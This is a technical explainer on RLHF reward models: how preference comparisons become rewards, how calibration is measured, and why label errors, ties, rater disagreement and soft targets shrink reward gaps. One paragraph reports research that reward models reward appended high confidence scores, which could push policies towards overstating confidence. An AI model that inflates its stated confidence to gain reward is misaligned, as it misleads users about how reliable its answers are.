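# Reward-model miscalibration in RLHF and what underestimated preference strength does to the fine-tuned model

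## How RLHF turns comparisons into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, but people can pick the better of two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

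RLHF has three stages, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces to earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues. Developers first train a pre-trained model on example answers, typically written by people. They then collect raters' comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. In the last stage, they train the language model to write responses that score well, so it learns from the raters only through those scores. The language model in this stage is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and a frozen copy of it from before this stage serves as the reference policy.

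### From choices to win probabilities

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how the comparisons were collected. Crowdworkers chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

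The interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers used these ratings only to discard comparisons with the weakest preference, and treated all the others as wins of equal weight. Lambert describes reducing the data to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. So a typical record includes which answer the worker preferred, but not how strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a current source. The second answer won, but we can't tell from a single label whether it would win 60 times in 100 or 99.

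Strength has to come back in through frequencies, and the usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

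The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, gives $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. This is the log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the number of wins per loss, so a reward gap directly expresses preference strength.

| Reward gap | Win probability of the higher-scored response | Wins per loss |
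|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |

Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward with about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Each equal increase in the reward gap adds less to the preference probability than the one before. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points and going from 2 to 3 adds seven, although both multiply the odds by the same factor.

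The model also assumes that score gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. People's preferences may not follow this pattern, but Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

### The loss, and what it leaves open

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They then adjust the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

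$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. With a gap of 0 the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 when the winner is behind by 2.

This loss can recover preference strength from binary labels. If people compare the same two responses many times and the first wins a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, the average loss is $-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. The slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted win probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the observed win rate $q$. For example, a response that wins 73 of 100 comparisons ends up with a reward about one point higher than the other's.

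That is the ideal case. In data like those of Bai and colleagues, one worker makes one choice per pair, so the network has to combine evidence from similar pairs. Whether the resulting gaps between its scores are the right size is an empirical question.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't determine their absolute level. Liu and colleagues show this for a reward model that is linear in its features, where training becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features and any constant drops out. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general version, calling two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the last stage of RLHF. One could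 add five points to every response to one prompt without changing either, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

Unlike adding a constant to every score, rescaling the scores changes the predicted win rates. Halving every score reduces a gap of 2 to a gap of 1, which lowers the predicted win rate from 88% to 73%, though the responses stay in the same order. Comparisons therefore determine the scale of the scores, at least in principle, but not their level.

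### What the policy maximises

Given a reward model, the last stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the responses that the policy itself writes to prompts from the training set. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt,

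$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed since RL training began. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the training objective for each unit of divergence.

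Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian and colleagues add that without a penalty the model's text loses coherence.

A toy case shows how the two terms trade against each other. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy writes each half the time. Moving to a 90/10 split in favour of the better one costs 0.37 units of divergence and raises the expected reward by 0.4 times the reward gap. Let β be 1. If the gap is 2, the move gains 0.8 and is well worth its price. If the gap is 0.5, it gains 0.2 and isn't, although the same response is still the better one. (The objective has an exact solution, in which gaps count only relative to β.)

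The value of β varies widely in practice. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of reward, which is about the gap between two responses when people prefer one to the other 52% of the time. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. According to Lambert, KL penalties have since become rarer as attention moved from human preferences to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and many training setups for reasoning have no KL penalty.

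This objective uses the reward model's raw score as the reward, the same score used to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The mathematics of comparisons doesn't require this. Bai and colleagues followed earlier work in using the raw score but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so. They expected that penalizing bad responses more heavily might improve the worst outputs. An accurate gap between two scores predicts how people will choose, but it doesn't follow that the gap is also the right amount of reward.

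### How training procedures use the scores

Several procedures optimize a policy for this objective or a close variant. The reinforcement-learning methods sample a response, compute its advantage (how much better it scored than a baseline), and raise or lower its probability in proportion. They differ mainly in the baseline they use and in how they limit the size of each update.

Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network to predict, at every token, how much reward is still to come, and the advantage measures how far the outcome exceeds that prediction. The reward model's score arrives only at the final token, and earlier tokens carry only their share of the KL penalty. PPO also clips its updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move a probability more than a set fraction away from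 its value under the policy that produced the sample. Ahmadian and colleagues found that this limit came into play less than 5% of the time on average in their RLHF runs.

The same researchers propose REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) as a simpler substitute that doesn't need the extra network. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. For example, four responses with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 get advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

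*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so the four responses above get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and doesn't alter the reward. GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also credits it with bringing a general-purpose model closer to human preferences.

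Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It involves no training, and only the order of the scores affects which response is returned. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly used N = 16 when they deployed it to collect better comparison data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It keeps the logistic loss from above but replaces each score with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$, so the policy's departure from the reference serves as the reward. A reward gap in DPO therefore measures how far the policy has shifted probability from the losing response to the winning one, relative to the reference.

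Suppose two reward models score the same three responses to a prompt. The first gives them 4, 2 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. Both rank the responses in the same order, so a test that counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score can't tell the models apart, and best-of-N returns the same answer with either. But the first model predicts that the top response beats the bottom one 98% of the time, and the second predicts 73%. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all start from the scores themselves. If the raters' true preferences match the first model and developers train with the second, does the difference affect the trained policy?

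## What it means to underestimate preference strength, and how it is measured

Raters can determine which of the two reward models in the last example is closer to the truth. For many pairs of responses where a model predicts a 73% win, we ask raters which response they prefer and count how often they choose the predicted winner.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted win probabilities match the observed win rates. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, states the condition formally. If $\hat p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$ is the predicted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, then

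$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid \hat p = p) = p \qquad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This condition applies only to gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the chance that a response is correct.

The condition also applies to groups of pairs, so a model can be calibrated on a group even when its gaps are wrong for the pairs within it. Suppose a model gives a gap of 1 to two equally common kinds of pair, and people prefer the higher-scored response 60% of the time in one kind and 86% in the other. The average is 73%, so the model is calibrated, although the gap should have been 0.4 for one kind and 1.8 for the other. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is right on average because it rained on 20% of some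 days and 40% of others. Even a model that gives every response the same score, and so predicts 50% for every pair, is perfectly calibrated as long as the order within pairs is random. Calibration tests the size of a model's gaps, so a good result is little evidence of how much the model has learned.

### Under-confidence as a slope

One can check whether gaps are too small by grouping pairs with similar predicted gaps, converting each group's observed win rate to log-odds, and plotting the result against the predicted gap. A calibrated model produces a line with a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means people's preferences are stronger than the gaps imply, so the model is under-confident, with predicted probabilities too close to one half. A slope below 1 means the model is over-confident.

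If the reward model is calibrated, people will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time for pairs with a predicted gap of 1. Suppose they choose it 82% of the time instead. The observed log-odds are then log(0.82/0.18), so the true gap is about 1.5. The ratio of the predicted gap to the true gap, here 1/1.5 or about 0.67, is the compression factor c. If c is the same for every pair, compression is uniform, and observed log-odds plotted against predicted gap form a line with slope 1/c.

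| Predicted gap | Predicted win rate | True gap if c = 0.67 | Observed win rate | Missing probability (percentage points) | Missing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.75 | 68% | 6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.5 | 82% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 95% | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 2 |

In the last two columns, from a gap of 1 upwards, the error in probability shrinks while the error in reward keeps growing, and RL uses the reward. In the bottom row, the reward model underestimates the gap by two points, but the only visible sign is that the lower-scored response wins two or three times per thousand comparisons, when the model predicted 18. A probability-based measure will therefore show little error on the pairs where the reward is furthest off.

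### An early measurement

Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of their reward models in 2022, before using them for RL. They plotted how often workers had chosen the higher-scored response against the difference in score, $\Delta$, alongside the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ that a calibrated model would follow. To get better statistics, they trained on 65% of the data and held out 35% (roughly 49,000 comparisons) instead of their usual 5% (roughly 7,000). Models trained only on helpfulness data were "very well calibrated", while those trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were "slightly under-confident".

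The researchers cared about calibration because the same scores would serve as rewards. If the scores are calibrated, a policy that really gains one point of reward should win about 73% of comparisons against the policy it started from, so the reward curve also predicts how often users will prefer the trained policy. They noted that this holds only if the users resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered. RL pushes scores upwards, and the researchers report significant robustness failures once training reached much higher scores.

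Their conversion of one point of reward into about 174 Elo points depends on the same assumption. The Elo scale defines the win rate as $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. Setting this equal to σ of the reward gap gives 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points per point of reward. If the reward model compresses gaps to 0.67 of their true size, one point of its reward corresponds to about 260 Elo points, and the standard conversion underestimates the policy's progress.

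The crowdworkers' strength ratings could have served as a separate check on the gaps. Bai and colleagues instead filtered out the weakest preferences, which probably affects the calibration result too. The models predict the remaining choices well, but without the near-ties, those choices are presumably more decisive than the workers' choices in general.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

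Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as ten equal bins between 0 and 1, and plots the observed win rate in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. According to *RewardUQ*, an under-confident reward model produces an S-shaped curve that is below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, while an over-confident model produces a line that is too flat.

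Small score gaps count as compressed only if people's preferences are stronger than the gaps imply. The smallest language model in the same work, with 0.6 billion parameters, mostly predicted win probabilities near one half, but it was slightly over-confident when it predicted a clear preference. Its small gaps alone therefore don't show that it compressed preferences.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

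$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed win rate}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. If half the pairs have a predicted gap of 1 and half a gap of 2, the compressed model in the table above has an ECE of about 0.08.

The ECE is easy to miscompute from preference data. A typical record lists the chosen response and then the rejected one. Comparing the predicted probability that the chosen response wins with the outcome gives the wrong ECE, because the chosen response always won. The observed win rate is 100% in every bin, so the ECE becomes one minus the average prediction. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 100 pairs, each with a reward gap of 1. It gives the winning response a 73% chance in 73 pairs and a 27% chance in the other 27. Its ECE should be 0, but this method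 gives 0.39. If the model tripled its gaps, it would be badly over-confident, yet its miscomputed ECE would fall to 0.29.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe the problem and fix it by entering each pair twice, once in each order, and recording a win the first time and a loss the second. Predictions then cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and can be right or wrong in every part of it. Using only the predicted probability that the higher-scored response wins, whether or not people chose it, gives the same ECE. *RewardUQ* also doubles its evaluation set this way. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead always puts the preferred item second and sets the label to 1, so its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

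Even a correct ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, because it adds up absolute differences. A model that predicts 73% where people choose the response 82% of the time has an ECE of 0.09, and so does a model that predicts 82% where people choose it 73% of the time. The first model's reward gaps are too small, and the second's are too large. A signed average can show the direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which concerns the confidence that language models state in their answers, lists a signed "calibration bias" next to ECE. For one untrained model, the ECE is 0.467 and the bias is −0.464, so nearly all of the error is in the same direction.

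If pairwise data includes every pair in both orders, the signed average error is always zero because the errors cancel. The analyst instead has to use the predicted probability that the higher-scored response wins, and subtract the average of these probabilities from the model's accuracy. A positive result means the model is under-confident.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature fitting measures both the direction and the size of the error. The analyst divides every gap by one number T, so that the predicted win probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/T)$, and picks the T that best predicts held-out comparisons. The model was under-confident if the best T is below 1, which enlarges the gaps, and over-confident if it is above 1, which shrinks them. Under uniform compression the best T is c, because dividing a gap by c restores its true size. In the worked case it would be 0.67.

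People more often use this procedure to repair predictions than to diagnose them. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies it to process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, and notes that it changes the sharpness of the probabilities but not the ranking. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found best-fit temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, which means every model was over-confident. Rescaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing which items they flagged, so a benchmark that scored only the flags would have missed the difference.

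T is a single factor, so if a reward model shrinks large gaps more than small ones, or gaps on one topic more than another, T averages over these differences and may fit no pair well. Isotonic regression, which *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* also uses, fits any curve that never decreases, so the correction can vary with the prediction. But it still applies the same correction to equal predictions on different topics.

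It also matters whether calibration is reported before or after such a fit. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations and describe it as well calibrated. Its scores run from 1 to 4, so the gap between two scores can't exceed 3 and was never meant as log-odds. They therefore fitted $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$ on half of the test data and measured calibration on the other half. That is reasonable for such a score, but the fitted slope $a$ corrects for any compression, so the remaining calibration error doesn't reveal it. Their main test of calibration is whether accuracy rises with the gap, which a compressed model can pass as easily as any other.

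### What the RewardBench 2 results show

Thies and colleagues measured ECE for many public reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four responses and one is marked correct. They left out the ties category, which allows several correct answers. From the leaderboard, they evaluated the reward models trained with Bradley-Terry. They converted each model's four scores for a prompt into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Then they pooled all the probabilities into ten bins.

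Across models, low ECE correlated strongly with high accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. One suggested explanation is that in mathematics a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well.

These results don't show whether the models' gaps are too small or too large, because the ECE here again adds up absolute differences. They also depend on the target. RewardBench 2 treats the correct answer as winning every time, so if people pick that answer 80% of the time, a reward model that predicts this accurately counts as under-confident. The appendix computes probabilities by dividing a response's score by the sum of the four scores, which makes sense for a Bradley-Terry model only if "score" means the exponentiated value $e^{r}$.

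### Accuracy, stated confidence and uncertainty

Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't depend on the size of the score gaps. A calibrated model should have low accuracy on pairs with small gaps. When the gap is 0.2, it should be right only 55% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their models' accuracy dropped on pairs where both responses scored highly, partly because two good responses usually have similar scores. Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues found lower calibration error in reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

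Much of the literature on "calibration in RLHF" concerns whether a language model's stated confidence in its answers is justified. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, connect that question to reward models. They took responses from the original RewardBench and appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they compared two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the response was bad. This bias in what gets rewarded could push a policy towards overstating its confidence. The "calibrated" reward model they propose rewards high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. It could do so with reward gaps of any size, so it could still underestimate preference strength.

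*InfAlign* (2024) calls reward models "typically miscalibrated" in yet another sense. It scored 100 responses from the reference policy for each of ten prompts and compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. On most prompts, the scores didn't rise evenly with rank. But a reward model can predict every win rate correctly and still fail this test, because the responses may not be evenly spaced in quality.

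Uncertainty about the score is also a separate issue. A gap of 0.2 may be based on plenty of evidence that people are split 55 to 45, or on very little evidence about responses of that kind. Because the gap is the same in both cases, *RewardUQ* adds an upper and a lower bound to each score to show how well the data determine the gap. More data would narrow the bounds in the first case without changing the gap much, but could change the gap a lot in the second.

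### Calibrated to what?

Each of these tests compares a model's predictions with a record of which answers won, and whether the model looks compressed can depend on the record used. Bai and colleagues' models predict the choices of crowdworkers. The company's own researchers agreed with those crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a model with the right gaps for one group may well have the wrong gaps for the other. *CHARM* (2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers, as its standard. It corrects reward models that value a particular language model's answers differently from those voters.

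Labels can also differ from what the same raters would say on reflection. Suppose that raters with enough time would prefer one response 95% of the time, a gap of 2.9, but they hurry, and 10% of their clicks land on the response they didn't mean. The recorded win rate is then 86%, a gap of 1.8. A reward model that learns this smaller gap is perfectly calibrated to the labels but compressed relative to the raters' considered view, with a c of about 0.62. No test on labels from the same hurried raters can detect this, because those labels are compressed too, but a test on a smaller set of slow, careful judgements could.

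A 73% win rate across a population may mean that each rater leans mildly towards the same response and would sometimes choose the other, or that 73% of raters firmly prefer one response and 27% firmly prefer the other. A reward gap of 1 gives the right probability for the next vote in both cases, but in the divided population it is far too small to reflect how strongly any one person feels, and it has the wrong sign for the 27%. A single reward model assigns only one gap to each pair of responses, so it cannot represent this difference. Thies and colleagues point to work by Halpern and colleagues that keeps this information by training several reward functions, so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' choices.

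## Why reward models make gaps too small

The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the win rate in the labels. A reward model can therefore learn score gaps that are too small for two reasons. Random errors, ties and disagreement between raters can bring the labels closer to an even split than the raters' real preferences are. Soft targets and regularisation can also keep the scores from spreading as far as the labels imply.

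### Random label errors

Suppose raters prefer one response with probability $p$ but record the wrong choice at a fixed rate ε, whatever the pair. The response then collects the correctly recorded wins plus the losses that someone entered as wins:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

The hurried raters in the previous section had an ε of 0.1, which turned a 95% preference into an 86% win rate. A reward model trained on such labels learns a gap equal to the log-odds of that win rate, $p'$.

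| True gap | Learned gap, 5% errors | Learned gap, 10% errors | Learned gap, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.18 | 0.84 |
| Ceiling | 2.94 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the preference labels are wrong, very small gaps are multiplied by about $1-2\varepsilon$. The learned gap also can't exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, because even a response that everyone prefers wins at most a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the recorded comparisons. With 10% errors, this limit is ln 9. At that error rate, a gap of 1 keeps 78% of its size and a gap of 6 keeps 36%, so no single compression factor applies to all gaps.

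The ceiling is guaranteed to hold only when the gap between two responses depends solely on comparisons of those two. Suppose A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, so A beats C by 6. With 10% errors, the labels imply gaps of 1.83, 1.83 and 2.18, but a model that gives each response one score must make the gap between A and C the sum of the other two. If raters compare each pair equally often, the loss is lowest when the gaps are about 1.46, 1.46 and 2.92. The widest gap is then above the ceiling, and the two narrower ones are smaller than the formula predicts.

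Agreement between annotators gives a rough upper limit on ε. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators agreed 73% of the time on the quality of responses to general instructions. If every disagreement were a mistake by people who shared the same view, each annotator's error rate would be about 16%, which would put the ceiling on the reward gap near 1.65. The true error rate is presumably lower, because close calls and differences of taste must explain some of the disagreement.

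To test label errors directly, the same researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs in four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy was largely unaffected until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Keeping 79% can mean doing little better than chance, because a model whose best accuracy is 65% would keep 77% of it by guessing. For every dataset and model size, flipping more labels moved the predicted win probabilities towards one half, as the formula implies.

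With UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic comparisons, the ECE fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The original gaps were probably too large for the test pairs, and the noise shrank them towards the right size. If the original model had been calibrated, the noise should have made the ECE worse: for a true gap of 1, the noisy model would predict a 59% win rate when the real one is 73%, an error of 0.14. However, the test pairs came from RewardBench, and a model can be over-confident on an unfamiliar benchmark and still have the right gaps on the kind of data it was trained on.

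### Ties

Raters often can't tell which of two responses is better, but many interfaces make them choose one. How these ties affect the learned reward gap depends on how they arise and what developers do with them.

A 1967 model by Rao and Kupper extends Bradley-Terry with a threshold of perception. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below this threshold. The model gives

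$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + \theta\, e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and the probability left over after both possible wins is the chance of a tie. A tie parameter θ of 1 gives back the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When θ is 2, two equally good responses tie one time in three.

With θ = 2 and a true gap of 1, the better response wins 57.6% of comparisons, the worse one wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. If raters have to choose and settle ties at random, the better response wins 71.0% of the time and the learned gap is 0.90. If developers drop the ties, the remaining odds are 57.6 to 15.5 and the learned gap is 1.31. The handling of ties can therefore make a reward model understate or overstate the gap, even when the raters and their preferences are the same.

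Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the general result for forced choices. Writing Δ for the true gap and $\hat\Delta$ for the learned one,

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-\Delta}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it pulls the gap towards zero. Its size never exceeds $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. For θ = 2, this limit is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, so a gap of 6 becomes 5.78. Forced ties therefore shrink small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, while random errors do the opposite.

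To check the theorem, the researchers simulated raters with a known reward function and broke ties at random. They trained one reward model with the ordinary loss and one with a loss that allows for ties. The ordinary model's gaps were further from the true gaps than the other model's, by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The direction agrees with the theorem, but these differences are much smaller than the maximum biases of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62.

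Their evidence from real responses is weaker. They corrected for the supposed bias while training a 160-million-parameter model with DPO on comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. Test accuracy rose from 53% without the correction to 60% at θ = 5. Converting compressed gaps back to true ones never changes which response scores higher, so this gain must come from some other effect of the correction on learning. A θ of 5 is also hard to reconcile with the data. It implies that equally good responses tie two times in three, and that even a pair with a gap of 3 ties 19% of the time. Liu, Ge and Zhu had two large language models look for ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in the same dataset, and one marked 847 pairs while the other marked 3,553. They had no ties labelled by people, so the size of this bias in human data remains unknown.

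Davidson's model of ties gives a different result. It keeps the ratio of wins to losses at $e^{\Delta}$ however many ties occur, so dropping the ties leaves the gap exactly right. Splitting them distorts the gap much more. If equally good responses tie half the time, as Chen and colleagues assume, the formula for a forced choice simplifies to a learned gap of exactly Δ/2, which is uniform compression with c = 0.5.

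Developers often remove close comparisons from preference data. The Llama 3 team, quoted by Chen and colleagues, discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO, and Bai and colleagues filtered out the weakest preferences. Ties probably don't shrink the gaps in such data, and under Rao and Kupper's model, removing ties inflates the gaps.

### Raters who disagree

Differences in what raters want can also make the gap too small, even without errors or ties. Suppose one rater is indifferent between two responses, a gap of 0, and another strongly prefers the first, a gap of 4. They have a 50% and a 98% chance of choosing the first response. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.05, but the average of their gaps is 2. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the average probability reflects little of how strong the second rater's preference is.

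Medical statisticians know this effect from patients grouped by hospital. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation for it, which they credit to Zeger and colleagues. Applied to raters whose gaps for a pair follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$, it becomes

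$$\hat\Delta \approx \frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,s^2}}$$

where 0.35 is the rounded square of $16\sqrt3/(15\pi)$. The pooled gap keeps about 86% of the average gap when $s$ is 1, 65% when $s$ is 2 and 49% when $s$ is 3. With $\bar\Delta = 2$ and $s = 2$, the formula gives about 1.3. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 1.24, or a vote share of 78%, so the approximation is close.

The spread $s$ surely varies with the subject. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. By their criteria, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of the disputed pairs, they attributed over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as verbosity, complexity and ambiguous prompts. Pooling should therefore shrink gaps more on questions of style than on questions of fact, provided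 the model can predict which pairs people disagree about.

The smaller gap isn't obviously an error, since it still predicts the next vote correctly and a gap of 2 would make over-confident predictions. Pavlou and colleagues show the same over-confidence in a simulation where they predicted outcomes at new hospitals by treating each one as average. The more the hospitals differed, the more over-confident the predictions became, with the calibration slope falling from 0.95 to 0.79. Shrinking the coefficients by the square-root formula raised the slope to 0.96.

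Whether pooling counts as compression depends on whether the target is the average of the raters' gaps or their vote share. If it is the average gap, a reward gap of 1.24 is too small. But log-odds measure how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care. A rater who always picks the answer with British spelling has an enormous gap and very little at stake, and averaging would give that rater a great deal of influence. For a system that serves a whole population, the vote share is at least as defensible a target.

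### Soft targets and regularisation

Developers sometimes weaken the labels on purpose. Ordinary training sets the chosen response's target probability of winning to 1. Label smoothing lowers this target to some $t$ below 1, as if the chosen response had won only a fraction $t$ of many comparisons. The loss for the pair is then lowest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is 2.94 when $t$ is 0.95. Smoothing by 5% gives the same loss, on average, as flipping 5% of the labels at random, so the formula and the ceiling for random errors also apply to smoothing.

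Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, measured how much gaps shrink in practice. They trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs each, using five different losses. A separate, simpler model estimated how clear each preference was, and the researchers used its estimates to soften the targets by 4% on average. They compared three ways of distributing this softening with training on hard labels, and measured the average gap on 22,561 new pairs. These are the results for the plain Bradley-Terry loss:

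| How the softening was distributed | Gap relative to the hard-label model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the same for every pair from a source | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| Intact: each pair keeps its own estimate | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Reassigned: estimates shuffled among pairs from a source | 0.82 | +0.07 |

Softening the targets by only 4% reduced the average gap by 10 to 18% and barely changed accuracy. With the other four losses, the intact targets also produced the largest gaps, 0.89 to 0.93 times the hard-label model's.

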